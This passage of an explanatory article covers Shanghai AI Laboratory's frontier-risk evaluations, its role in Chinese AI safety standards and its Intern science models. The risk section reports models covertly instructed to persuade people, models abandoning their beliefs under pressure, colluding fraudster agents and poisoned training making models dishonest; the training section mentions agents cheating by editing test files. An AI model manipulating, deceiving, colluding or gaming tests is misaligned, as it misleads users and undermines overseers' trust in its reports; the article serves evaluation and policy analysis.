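| Strategic deception and scheming | Most models green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Uncontrolled AI research and development | All models green |
| Self-replication | Most models green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Collusion between AI agents | No zone assigned |

The persuasion tests show how the team arrived at a zone. It recruited 8,913 people, who rated their agreement with statements on a scale from 1 to 10. One statement was that AI should help judges with decisions such as sentencing. Each person then discussed the topic with a model for more than five turns. The model posed as a helpful assistant but had instructions to push the person towards the opposite view. Afterwards the person gave a second rating, and the team calculated the shift $V$:

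$$V = \begin{cases} \text{final} - \text{initial} & \text{if the initial rating was 5 or less} \\ \text{initial} - \text{final} & \text{if it was 6 or more} \end{cases}$$

The team counted any positive shift as successful persuasion, even if a person only moved from 3 to 4 and still disagreed. If $S$ is the share of successful conversations, the safety score is $1 - S$. The team set the yellow line at 0.4, so a model enters the yellow zone when it succeeds in more than 60% of conversations.

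By the team's own rule, eight of the nine models were in the green zone for persuading people. Only Claude Sonnet 4 exceeded the limit, succeeding in 63.1% of its conversations. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 58.3%, and Qwen2.5-72B had the lowest rate, at 41.1%.

The yellow rating for most models depends on further experiments, in which they tried to persuade OpenAI's o4-mini instead of a person. On the same topics, eight of ten models had success rates above 60%, and Claude Sonnet 4 reached 93.7%. But the team found that models are much easier to persuade than people, with an average success rate of 76% against models and 51% against people, and warned against treating models as direct substitutes for people. The report's abstract attributes the yellow rating to the models' influence on humans, but the results with human participants do not support that.

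The red line for persuasion is severe or autonomous mass manipulation, which the team acknowledged it could not test for with single conversations. Its headline finding that no model crossed a red line is therefore uninformative about persuasion.

In the deception tests, the team first asked each model neutral questions to learn what it "believed", then pressured it to say something else. The honesty score, the share of cases in which the two answers agreed, ranged from 45% for DeepSeek-V3 to 94% for Claude Sonnet 4. Greater knowledge did not guarantee honesty, as Gemini 2.5 Flash answered the neutral questions correctly 84% of the time but had an honesty score of only 49%.

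To study collusion, the team simulated a social network with 100 ordinary users and 10 fraudsters, all played by AI models. Fraudsters running on DeepSeek-R1 cheated 41% of the users when they could coordinate, but only 17% when they had to work alone. This is good evidence that tests of single agents can miss a serious danger. But one Qwen model played all the ordinary users, so the 41% doesn't measure how many real people would fall for the same tricks.

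The team also plotted safety against capability, as the AI-45° Law suggests. For each capability test, it rescaled the results so that the worst model scored 0 and the best scored 1. Adding a stronger model to the group would therefore lower the other models' capability scores, even if those models hadn't changed. The charts can show that more capable models tended to be more persuasive, but not how far any model is from a 45-degree line.

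Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) published version 1.5 of the report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, in February. They reassessed five of the seven areas, leaving out biological and chemical risks and collusion, and tested 13 newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2. They again tested no Intern model. Their summary table no longer assigns zones, so it is hard to tell whether the overall risk had risen.

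In the update, Liu and colleagues found that replacing 1 to 5% of a model's training examples with flawed ones could make it dishonest on unrelated subjects. Their training method against manipulation reduced shifts in models' opinions by up to 62%. Simple safety reminders in the prompt gave only superficial protection to agents that were learning bad behaviour from their own stored memories and tools. In hacking exercises, the models solved easy and medium problems but failed those that required long planning. That result applies only to models available by the end of January 2026, and newer ones are considerably more capable.

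### National standards and foreign exchanges

MERICS described the laboratory in 2024 as leading China's work on standards for large language models. Zhou is vice-chair of an AI standards committee under the industry ministry. In March 2026, TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, set up a working group on AI safety called WG9 and made him its chair. AI Safety in China, a newsletter from Concordia AI, reports that a more general group on emerging technologies, including quantum computing, had previously handled most of this work.

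WG9 is to survey existing standards, propose an overall system and draft new standards. SESEC's *TC260 Standards Week 2026*, a report from a European standards office in China, counted 89 member organisations, including some foreign-invested companies. By its second full meeting, in May, the group had 16 proposed national standards to discuss, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026). TC260's priorities for the year include safety limits for AI agents, protections built into models and a way to grade AI applications by risk. Chinese national standards are mostly voluntary, but regulators can refer to them when they review AI services, so the group's choices may affect developers.

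Zhou shares control of these standards. WG9's four vice-chairs come from the national cyber emergency team, a research institute of the police ministry, an information security testing centre and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry. The conference agenda published by SESEC (2026) lists TC260's chairman as Wang Jingtao, a deputy director of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator.

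China also has a safety network, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces to a small group of scientists who took up AI safety in the late 2010s. Before CnAISDA existed, MERICS predicted that the laboratory would have an important role whether China chose a single safety institute or a network. The laboratory's role in CnAISDA is less clear than its role in TC260.

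Zhou sits on the steering committee of the Singapore Consensus, an international agreement among researchers on priorities for AI safety. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists him in a personal capacity beside Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and other prominent scientists. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites version 1.5 of the laboratory's risk framework. The citation shows some international recognition, but it is not an independent endorsement, because Zhou and the head of Concordia AI both helped steer the document.

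At WG9's first meeting, Zhou proposed that countries recognise each other's test results, which would require them to trust each other's testers. He told TIME (*Zhou Bowen*, 2026) that China and the United States could share testing methods and incident reports without adopting the same system of government oversight. The proposal has a receptive audience in China. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers have been preparing for some of the same loss-of-control risks that worry researchers at Anthropic.

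### One body as builder, tester and standard-setter

That trust is harder to earn because the laboratory builds models and tests those of its competitors, while its director leads the group that drafts the standards. Zhou himself was scientific director of the 2025 risk report, and Tsinghua University's *Foundational AI theory and core frontier technologies* describes him as leader of the teams behind InternVL and the newer Intern-S science models. A laboratory in this position could choose tests that suit its own models or set thresholds that burden its rivals, though there is no evidence that Shanghai AI Laboratory has done so.

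The best defence of the arrangement is that testing advanced AI takes people who know how to build it, and few people in government do. A tester who can't get a model to perform at its best will underestimate the danger. MERICS similarly notes that the European AI Office lacks the technical depth of institutions like the laboratory. Zhou told TIME that "Safety is not a brake on AI innovation".

Safety expertise can also come from bodies that have no models of their own to promote. The UK's AI Security Institute tests advanced models without releasing competing ones, and the laboratory's team used the institute's software, Inspect, for part of its 2025 report. China has other testers too, including CAICT, which added deception and loss of control to its safety benchmark in February 2026, according to AI Safety in China.

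The need for expertise justifies giving the laboratory a large part in testing and standards, but it does not explain why both risk reports omit the Intern models. Leaving them out spared the laboratory from grading its own work, but it also means that the laboratory has published risk results under this framework for its competitors' models and not for its own. Because the Intern models' weights are open, CAICT or a foreign institute could easily run the same tests on them and publish the scores.

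## Scientific models and the AGI for Science programme, 2025 to 2026

Since mid-2025 the laboratory has built its main Intern models for scientific research, as part of a programme called AGI for Science (AGI4S), a name it introduced in 2024. The laboratory doesn't assume that AGI has to exist before AI can advance science. In *“AGI4S六问”之再思考* (2026), the text of a September speech, Zhou described a partnership in which AI speeds up research, and research gives AI harder problems and more reliable feedback.

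### Research as the next coding

*周伯文WAIC主旨演讲* (谢, 2026) reports a July speech in which Zhou said that AI's success rate on coding tasks had risen from under 5% to over 88% in eighteen months. Over the same period, the best models stayed at about 3% on an Allen Institute test of complete research projects. Zhou attributed the difference to feedback, because a program passes or fails its tests within seconds, while an experiment can take months and about nine in ten fail. Zhou said even expert judgement can mislead, citing papers that one AI conference rejects and the next names as its best.

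He therefore wants models to learn from the whole record of a project: the conditions, each action, its result and any correction. The record would include the failures that journals seldom publish. His slogan for the idea is "research is the next coding".

The diagnosis is plausible, but better records don't make experiments faster. Reinforcement learning uses a very large number of scored attempts. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), the technical report on one of the laboratory's newest science models, describes training batches of 8,192 completed answers each. No ordinary laboratory could run that many experiments for every small adjustment to a model. Simulations can replace some of those experiments, but only where they are accurate.

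### Intern-S1 and Intern-S1-Pro

The first science model, Intern-S1, appeared in mid-2025. InternLM lists it at 241 billion parameters, with a 9-billion-parameter "mini" version. The laboratory's largest InternVL3.5 model also has 241 billion parameters and uses Alibaba's Qwen3, so Intern-S1 probably uses Qwen3 too.

*Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) introduced a trillion-parameter successor to Intern-S1 in March 2026. The team built it by enlarging Intern-S1, a mixture-of-experts model, with copies of its existing experts. They sorted the experts into eight groups, each on its own processors, and had the router choose one expert from every group so that all the processors had the same amount of work. The new model was four times the size of Intern-S1, but training efficiency fell by only about 20%.

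In a trial on a 30-billion-parameter model, the team gave every group copies of the experts that the router had most often ranked first or second. After 2,000 training steps, the enlarged model did slightly better than the original. When the groups received different experts instead, performance fell by more than 20 points.

Continued pre-training used 6 trillion tokens of text and images. Captions in scientific papers often comment on a figure without describing it, so the team used other models to write 270 billion tokens of new descriptions. It also rewrote chemical database entries as ordinary sentences. The finished model covered more than 100 specialised tasks, and *Intern-S1-Pro* reports that the model beat some specialist models trained on similar data. If that result holds, a large general model can gain from learning many sciences together.

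### How the laboratory trained Intern-S2-Preview

Intern-S2-Preview comes in two sizes, with 35 billion and 397 billion parameters. InternLM says the smaller model matches Intern-S1-Pro on several scientific tasks. It uses only about 3 billion parameters at a time, according to *Intern S2 Preview*, vLLM's guide to running the model, and fits on a single high-end processor.

The team first continued pre-training the model on scientific documents. It also trained the model on images of whole pages to preserve layout that text extraction can lose. A vision encoder turned each page into a sequence of vectors, and the model learned to pick the next vector from a set of candidates. For other documents, the team extracted text and images with MinerU and kept a page only if its images made the text easier for a language model to predict. This removed most advertisements and decorative pictures.

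Supervised fine-tuning then trained the model to imitate good answers and examples of tool use. Intern-S1-Pro and other open models generated many of the reasoning examples, which language models and human experts checked.

The team then used reinforcement learning to train two expert models from this one. They trained one on reasoning problems with checkable answers. Training favoured shorter correct answers, but only on questions the model already got right often enough, so it could still reason at length on hard ones. A small draft model predicted several tokens ahead for the main model to check, which made the process about 1.7 times as fast.

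The other expert was trained as an agent, a model that works through a task in many steps with tools such as a command line. Its coding and computer tasks came from seven public collections totalling about 215,000 tasks, and an automatic generator produced further tasks. Automatic tests scored its work. An agent can cheat by looking up the published fix or editing the test files, so the team removed each project's later history and hid the real tests until the agent had finished.

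The last stage, on-policy distillation, merged the two experts into one model. A "student" model first imitated answers from both. It then wrote its own answers, and the relevant expert calculated a probability for each token. Training made a token more likely if the expert gave it a higher probability than the student had, such as 0.6 rather than 0.3. The student therefore got feedback on every token, whereas reinforcement learning would give one score for a whole answer.

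### Memory Decoder

A research group may want the model to know more about its field, but training the whole model further could damage its other skills. The laboratory therefore built Memory Decoder, a small model that runs beside the main one. To train Memory Decoder, the team collected questions and answers from one field. For each point in an answer, the team found similar passages in the collection and noted which tokens followed them. Memory Decoder learned to predict those tokens, and so stored the collection's patterns in its parameters.

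At each step both models give probabilities for the next token, and a router combines them:

$$p_{\text{final}} = (1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{S2}} + \lambda\,p_{\text{mem}}$$

Here $p_{\text{S2}}$ is the main model's probability, $p_{\text{mem}}$ is the memory's, and $\lambda$ is the weight the router gives the memory, between 0 and 1. If the main model gives a token a probability of 0.2, the memory gives it 0.7, and $\lambda$ is 0.4, the combined probability is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.40. The team trained the router to raise $\lambda$ on questions from the chosen field and lower it on others.

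Adding a biology memory with 4 billion parameters raised the 397-billion-parameter model's average score on Biology-Instructions from 56.92 to 60.32. Biology-Instructions is a set of 21 tasks on DNA, RNA and protein sequences. Scores rose on 14 tasks and fell on seven, including four of the five protein tasks, so the memory evidently helped more with DNA and RNA than with proteins. Scores on six general and scientific tests stayed close to the original model's.

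### How good the results are

The most useful comparison is with Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B, because it is very probably the base model. Neither the technical report nor InternLM's page for the 397-billion-parameter model names a base, but the two models are exactly the same size, the smaller Intern-S2-Preview starts from Qwen3.5, and the report mentions Gated DeltaNet, an unusual component that Qwen3.5 also uses. If Qwen3.5-397B is the base, the difference between the first two columns shows what the laboratory's own training added.

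| Test | Intern-S2-Preview-397B | Qwen3.5-397B | Best closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology-Instructions (biological sequences) | 56.92 | 4.49 | 13.87 |
| MP20 (crystal structures) | 67.88 | 6.15 | 16.75 |
| Mol-Instructions (molecules and proteins) | 52.37 | 11.65 | 40.49 |
| MolecularIQ (reasoning about molecules) | 61.49 | 41.48 | 76.41 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 49.11 | 46.35 | 56.21 |
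| ResearchClawBench (complete research projects) | 18.44 | 15.86 | 21.74 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 89.75 | 87.80 | 91.00 |

The closed models were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, all of which now have successors.

The largest gaps are probably due to training on similar tasks. In MP20, a model must predict the exact position of every atom in a crystal from its chemical composition. The dataset has 27,136 training examples and 9,046 test questions. *Intern-S2-Preview* does not explicitly say that the team trained the model on those examples, but InternLM credits its results on crystal structures to joint reinforcement learning on scientific tasks. A general model such as Gemini may never have been trained to write out a crystal in this form. The report also calls MP20 an "internal" test set, so outsiders would need the laboratory's version to reproduce the result.

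Biology-Instructions and Mol-Instructions are also both training datasets and tests. The laboratory's training added less than three points on the two tests closest to ordinary research work. ResearchClawBench gives an agent raw data and related literature from one of 40 real studies, then compares the agent's report with the original findings. GLM-5.2, an open general-purpose model, had the best score, 23.35.

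The large gaps do not show that the model reasons better about science than its rivals, though a chemist who needs crystal structures may not care why it is good at them. A fairer test would train Qwen3.5 or a specialist crystal model on the same examples and compare the results.

The evidence of progress is better in time series, such as earthquake recordings and heart signals. Intern-S2-Preview beat the much larger Intern-S1-Pro on seven of the nine tasks that both could do. It can also forecast, using a separate module that produces numbers directly instead of writing them as text. Its forecasting error was lower than that of every specialised forecasting model on six of seven tasks, but the error was still about 60% or more on five of them, too high for much practical use.

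The full Intern-S2 followed in September 2026. Zhao (2026), in *六款大模型上线国家超算互联网AI社区*, reported that it led open models on tests of rigorous mathematical proof and matched Gemini 3.1 Pro, but did not give its size or base model. The laboratory released it through the national supercomputing network, a state-backed service where developers can download the weights. Six models from five Chinese developers appeared there within a month, giving users in China a domestic alternative to Hugging Face.

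### Agents and borrowed base models

Two of those six came from the laboratory. The other was Atria Dawn Preview, an agent model for research and engineering. *Atria Dawn* (2026) lists contact addresses at Fudan University and describes a model built on a 744-billion-parameter base from Z.ai. Zhao identifies the base as GLM-5.2. Z.ai is a Beijing company that grew out of a Tsinghua research group, according to the Beijing government's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Achieves Major Breakthrough*.

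Atria Dawn had the highest score on five of 16 benchmarks, but many competitors' scores were missing. Of those five, only AutomationBench had results for all six competitors. Another of the five was CyberGym, which tests how well a model analyses security flaws. That skill is useful to attackers as well as defenders, and anyone can download the model. On SWE-bench Pro, a software engineering test, Atria Dawn scored 59.6 and Claude Opus 5 scored 74.7.

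*Atria Dawn* also examines how people and AI agents divided the work of building the model, using 769 task records from 56 participants. Agents often proposed methods and carried out revisions, while people made most of the final decisions. Participants estimated that about a third of the completed AI-assisted tasks would have been infeasible without AI. The study had no comparison group working without AI, and these self-reported estimates support a much more modest conclusion than the paper's subtitle, "The Dawn of Agentic Superintelligence".

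The laboratory's work on research agents began earlier. *JANUS* (2026), a paper on autonomous research, cites the laboratory's InternAgent-1.5, a February 2026 framework for long scientific projects. *Sage-A1.5* (2026) presented a 35-billion-parameter agent that can give parts of a task to copies of itself and combine their findings. Its training resembles Zhou's idea of learning from failure. While one model researched a question, a supervisor model reviewed the evidence and suggested a new direction whenever the search stalled or reached an important conclusion. The team then rewrote these reviews as the first model's own thoughts and trained Sage-A1.5 on the result so that it would learn to check itself. However, the failures were unproductive web searches, which take far less time than failed experiments.

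Sage-Interaction (November 2026) is a 9-billion-parameter model for live conversation. It can listen while it speaks, handle interruptions and pass harder tasks to a background agent. 杨 (2026) reports in *上海AI Lab开源全双工多模态模型Sage-Interaction* that it builds on MiniCPM-o 4.5, another open Chinese model.

| Model | Parameters | Starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Intern-S1 | 241 billion | Probably Qwen3 |
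| Intern-S1-Pro | 1 trillion | Intern-S1 |
| Intern-S2-Preview | 35 billion | Qwen3.5 |
| Intern-S2-Preview-397B | 397 billion | Very probably Qwen3.5 |
| Atria Dawn Preview | 744 billion | GLM-5.2 |
| Sage-Interaction | 9 billion | MiniCPM-o 4.5 |

Starting from other developers' models is sensible for a laboratory with scarce chips, because companies such as Alibaba have already paid for the general training and the laboratory can use its computing power for science. But if Alibaba and Z.ai stopped releasing their weights, the laboratory would have to return to training its own base models, as it did for InternLM. Using others' models also makes credit harder to assign, especially when the laboratory does not name the base model. An earlier version of InternLM's page for the smaller Intern-S2-Preview did not mention Qwen3.5 either.

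### The Duanyan platform

In July 2026, Zhou launched Duanyan (端砚), a platform for scientific discovery named after a prized type of inkstone. The laboratory intends it to supply the feedback that research lacks. A scientist states a problem, and AI agents propose hypotheses and run simulations. The platform sends promising experiments to laboratory equipment at several sites and returns the results to the model. It records every step so that others can trace a conclusion, and it can keep sensitive data on the user's machines.

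According to 谢, the platform also uses an architecture called Mobius, which stores knowledge separately from the parts of the model that reason. The laboratory has released a 35-billion-parameter model based on this design, *Intern S2 Mobius*.

The best-known result comes from Zhang Shuyi's group at Tsinghua, which used Duanyan to improve a protein by directed evolution, a method in which researchers alter a protein, test the variants and build on the best ones. After two rounds, the group had a new combination of mutations that performed 77% better than the best version previously reported in *Nature* and 50 times better than the natural protein. Some key mutations were in a region that biologists had thought unimportant. These figures imply that the earlier version was already about 28 times better than the natural protein, so others had made most of the improvement before Duanyan was used.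 谢 does not name the protein or say how many variants were tested, so it is hard to judge how much work the platform saved.

Zhou also described a project with Wuhan University on using electricity to make chemicals. The researchers faced nearly 2 million possible combinations of process settings. Zhou said the platform had cut development time to one or two years, from five to ten. The longer figure is an estimate of how long the work would have taken without the platform, and he cited no published study.

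### The Ghys proof

The laboratory's strongest scientific result so far is in mathematics. In October 2026 it announced that Intern-S2 had helped prove the three-dimensional case of a conjecture by the French mathematician Étienne Ghys.

The conjecture is about chaotic motion in a closed space. A baker kneading dough stretches it in one direction and squeezes it in another, so two raisins that start close together soon end up far apart. An Anosov diffeomorphism is a smooth, reversible map that does this at every point of a space. A simple example acts on a torus, the doughnut-shaped surface formed by joining the opposite edges of a square. It sends each point $(x, y)$ to $(2x + y,\; x + y)$ and keeps only the fractional parts. Each application stretches one direction by a factor of about 2.62 and shrinks another by the same factor.

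In 1995 Ghys considered maps of this kind on spaces described by complex numbers, where the map must also respect the complex structure. He conjectured that every such map is equivalent to a standard algebraic one. If he is right, only a torus or one of a few related regular forms can have such maps.

Ghys proved the conjecture in two complex dimensions. *Codimension-one holomorphic Anosov diffeomorphisms* (Zhang, 2026) proves it for any space in which either the stretching or the shrinking directions have complex dimension one. This covers every three-dimensional case, because the two dimensions add up to three and so one of them must be one. In higher dimensions the conjecture is still open in general.

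The proof has three main steps. Zhang first showed that the space has the overall shape of a torus. Ghys had proved this under an extra assumption about how the motion mixes the space, and Zhang removed that assumption by finding coordinates in which an awkward family of maps becomes linear. In three or more dimensions, a space shaped like a torus can still have a non-standard complex structure. Zhang therefore showed next that the stretching and shrinking directions vary from point to point in a way that respects the complex structure, and finally used this to rule out the non-standard structures.

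雷峰网's *上海AI实验室“书生-S2”大模型进入前沿数学研究流程*, an article on a Chinese technology news site, credits the result to a team under Xu Disheng, a professor at Great Bay University, that had worked on the problem for years. Xu had tried the three-dimensional case with the Fields medallist Artur Avila without finding a workable approach, and later proved weaker results with his student Zhang. In March 2026 Xu became a visiting scholar at the laboratory, where he pointed out weaknesses in the model and its software as the engineers improved them. Zhang is the paper's only author, and he thanks Xu for discussions and for arranging Zhang's stay at the laboratory.

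By August the system could break a problem into smaller ones and work on many of them at once. Its first attempt at the conjecture produced a 400-page report. Xu and Zhang picked out the promising ideas, marked the dead ends and gave instructions for the next round. Over seven rounds, the system's map of the problem grew from 15 sub-problems to 389. The output included dozens of new lines of argument and ran to more than a thousand pages, compared with about 18 in the finished paper.

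A team at Peking University under Dong Bin and Liu Ruochuan then checked the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every logical step. Up to 100 AI agents worked at once, using the team's own software, SHEAF. In about five days they wrote roughly 550,000 lines of code, covering the paper's four main theorems and the earlier results by Ghys that it relies on. Jiang Jiedong and Wu Bin carried out the project and checked that the final statement in Lean matched the theorem in the paper, which a computer can't do alone.

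The Lean check shows whether the proof is correct, but not how much of it came from the model. Zhang states that an internal version of Intern-S2 helped develop "the mathematical ideas and arguments" over many rounds of dialogue, and that he verified all of them himself. Neither he nor 雷峰网 identifies which steps the model found. Two experts could judge each round of ideas by reading them, without waiting for experiments, so the method also avoided the difficulty at the centre of Zhou's argument.

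雷峰网 adds that Xie Junyi, a Peking University mathematician, had tried the problem with GPT-6 and found no proof. It treats this as a sign of Intern-S2's distinctive value. The comparison is weak because GPT-6 did not get the same help as Intern-S2, which had specially built software and months of guidance from two specialists in the problem.
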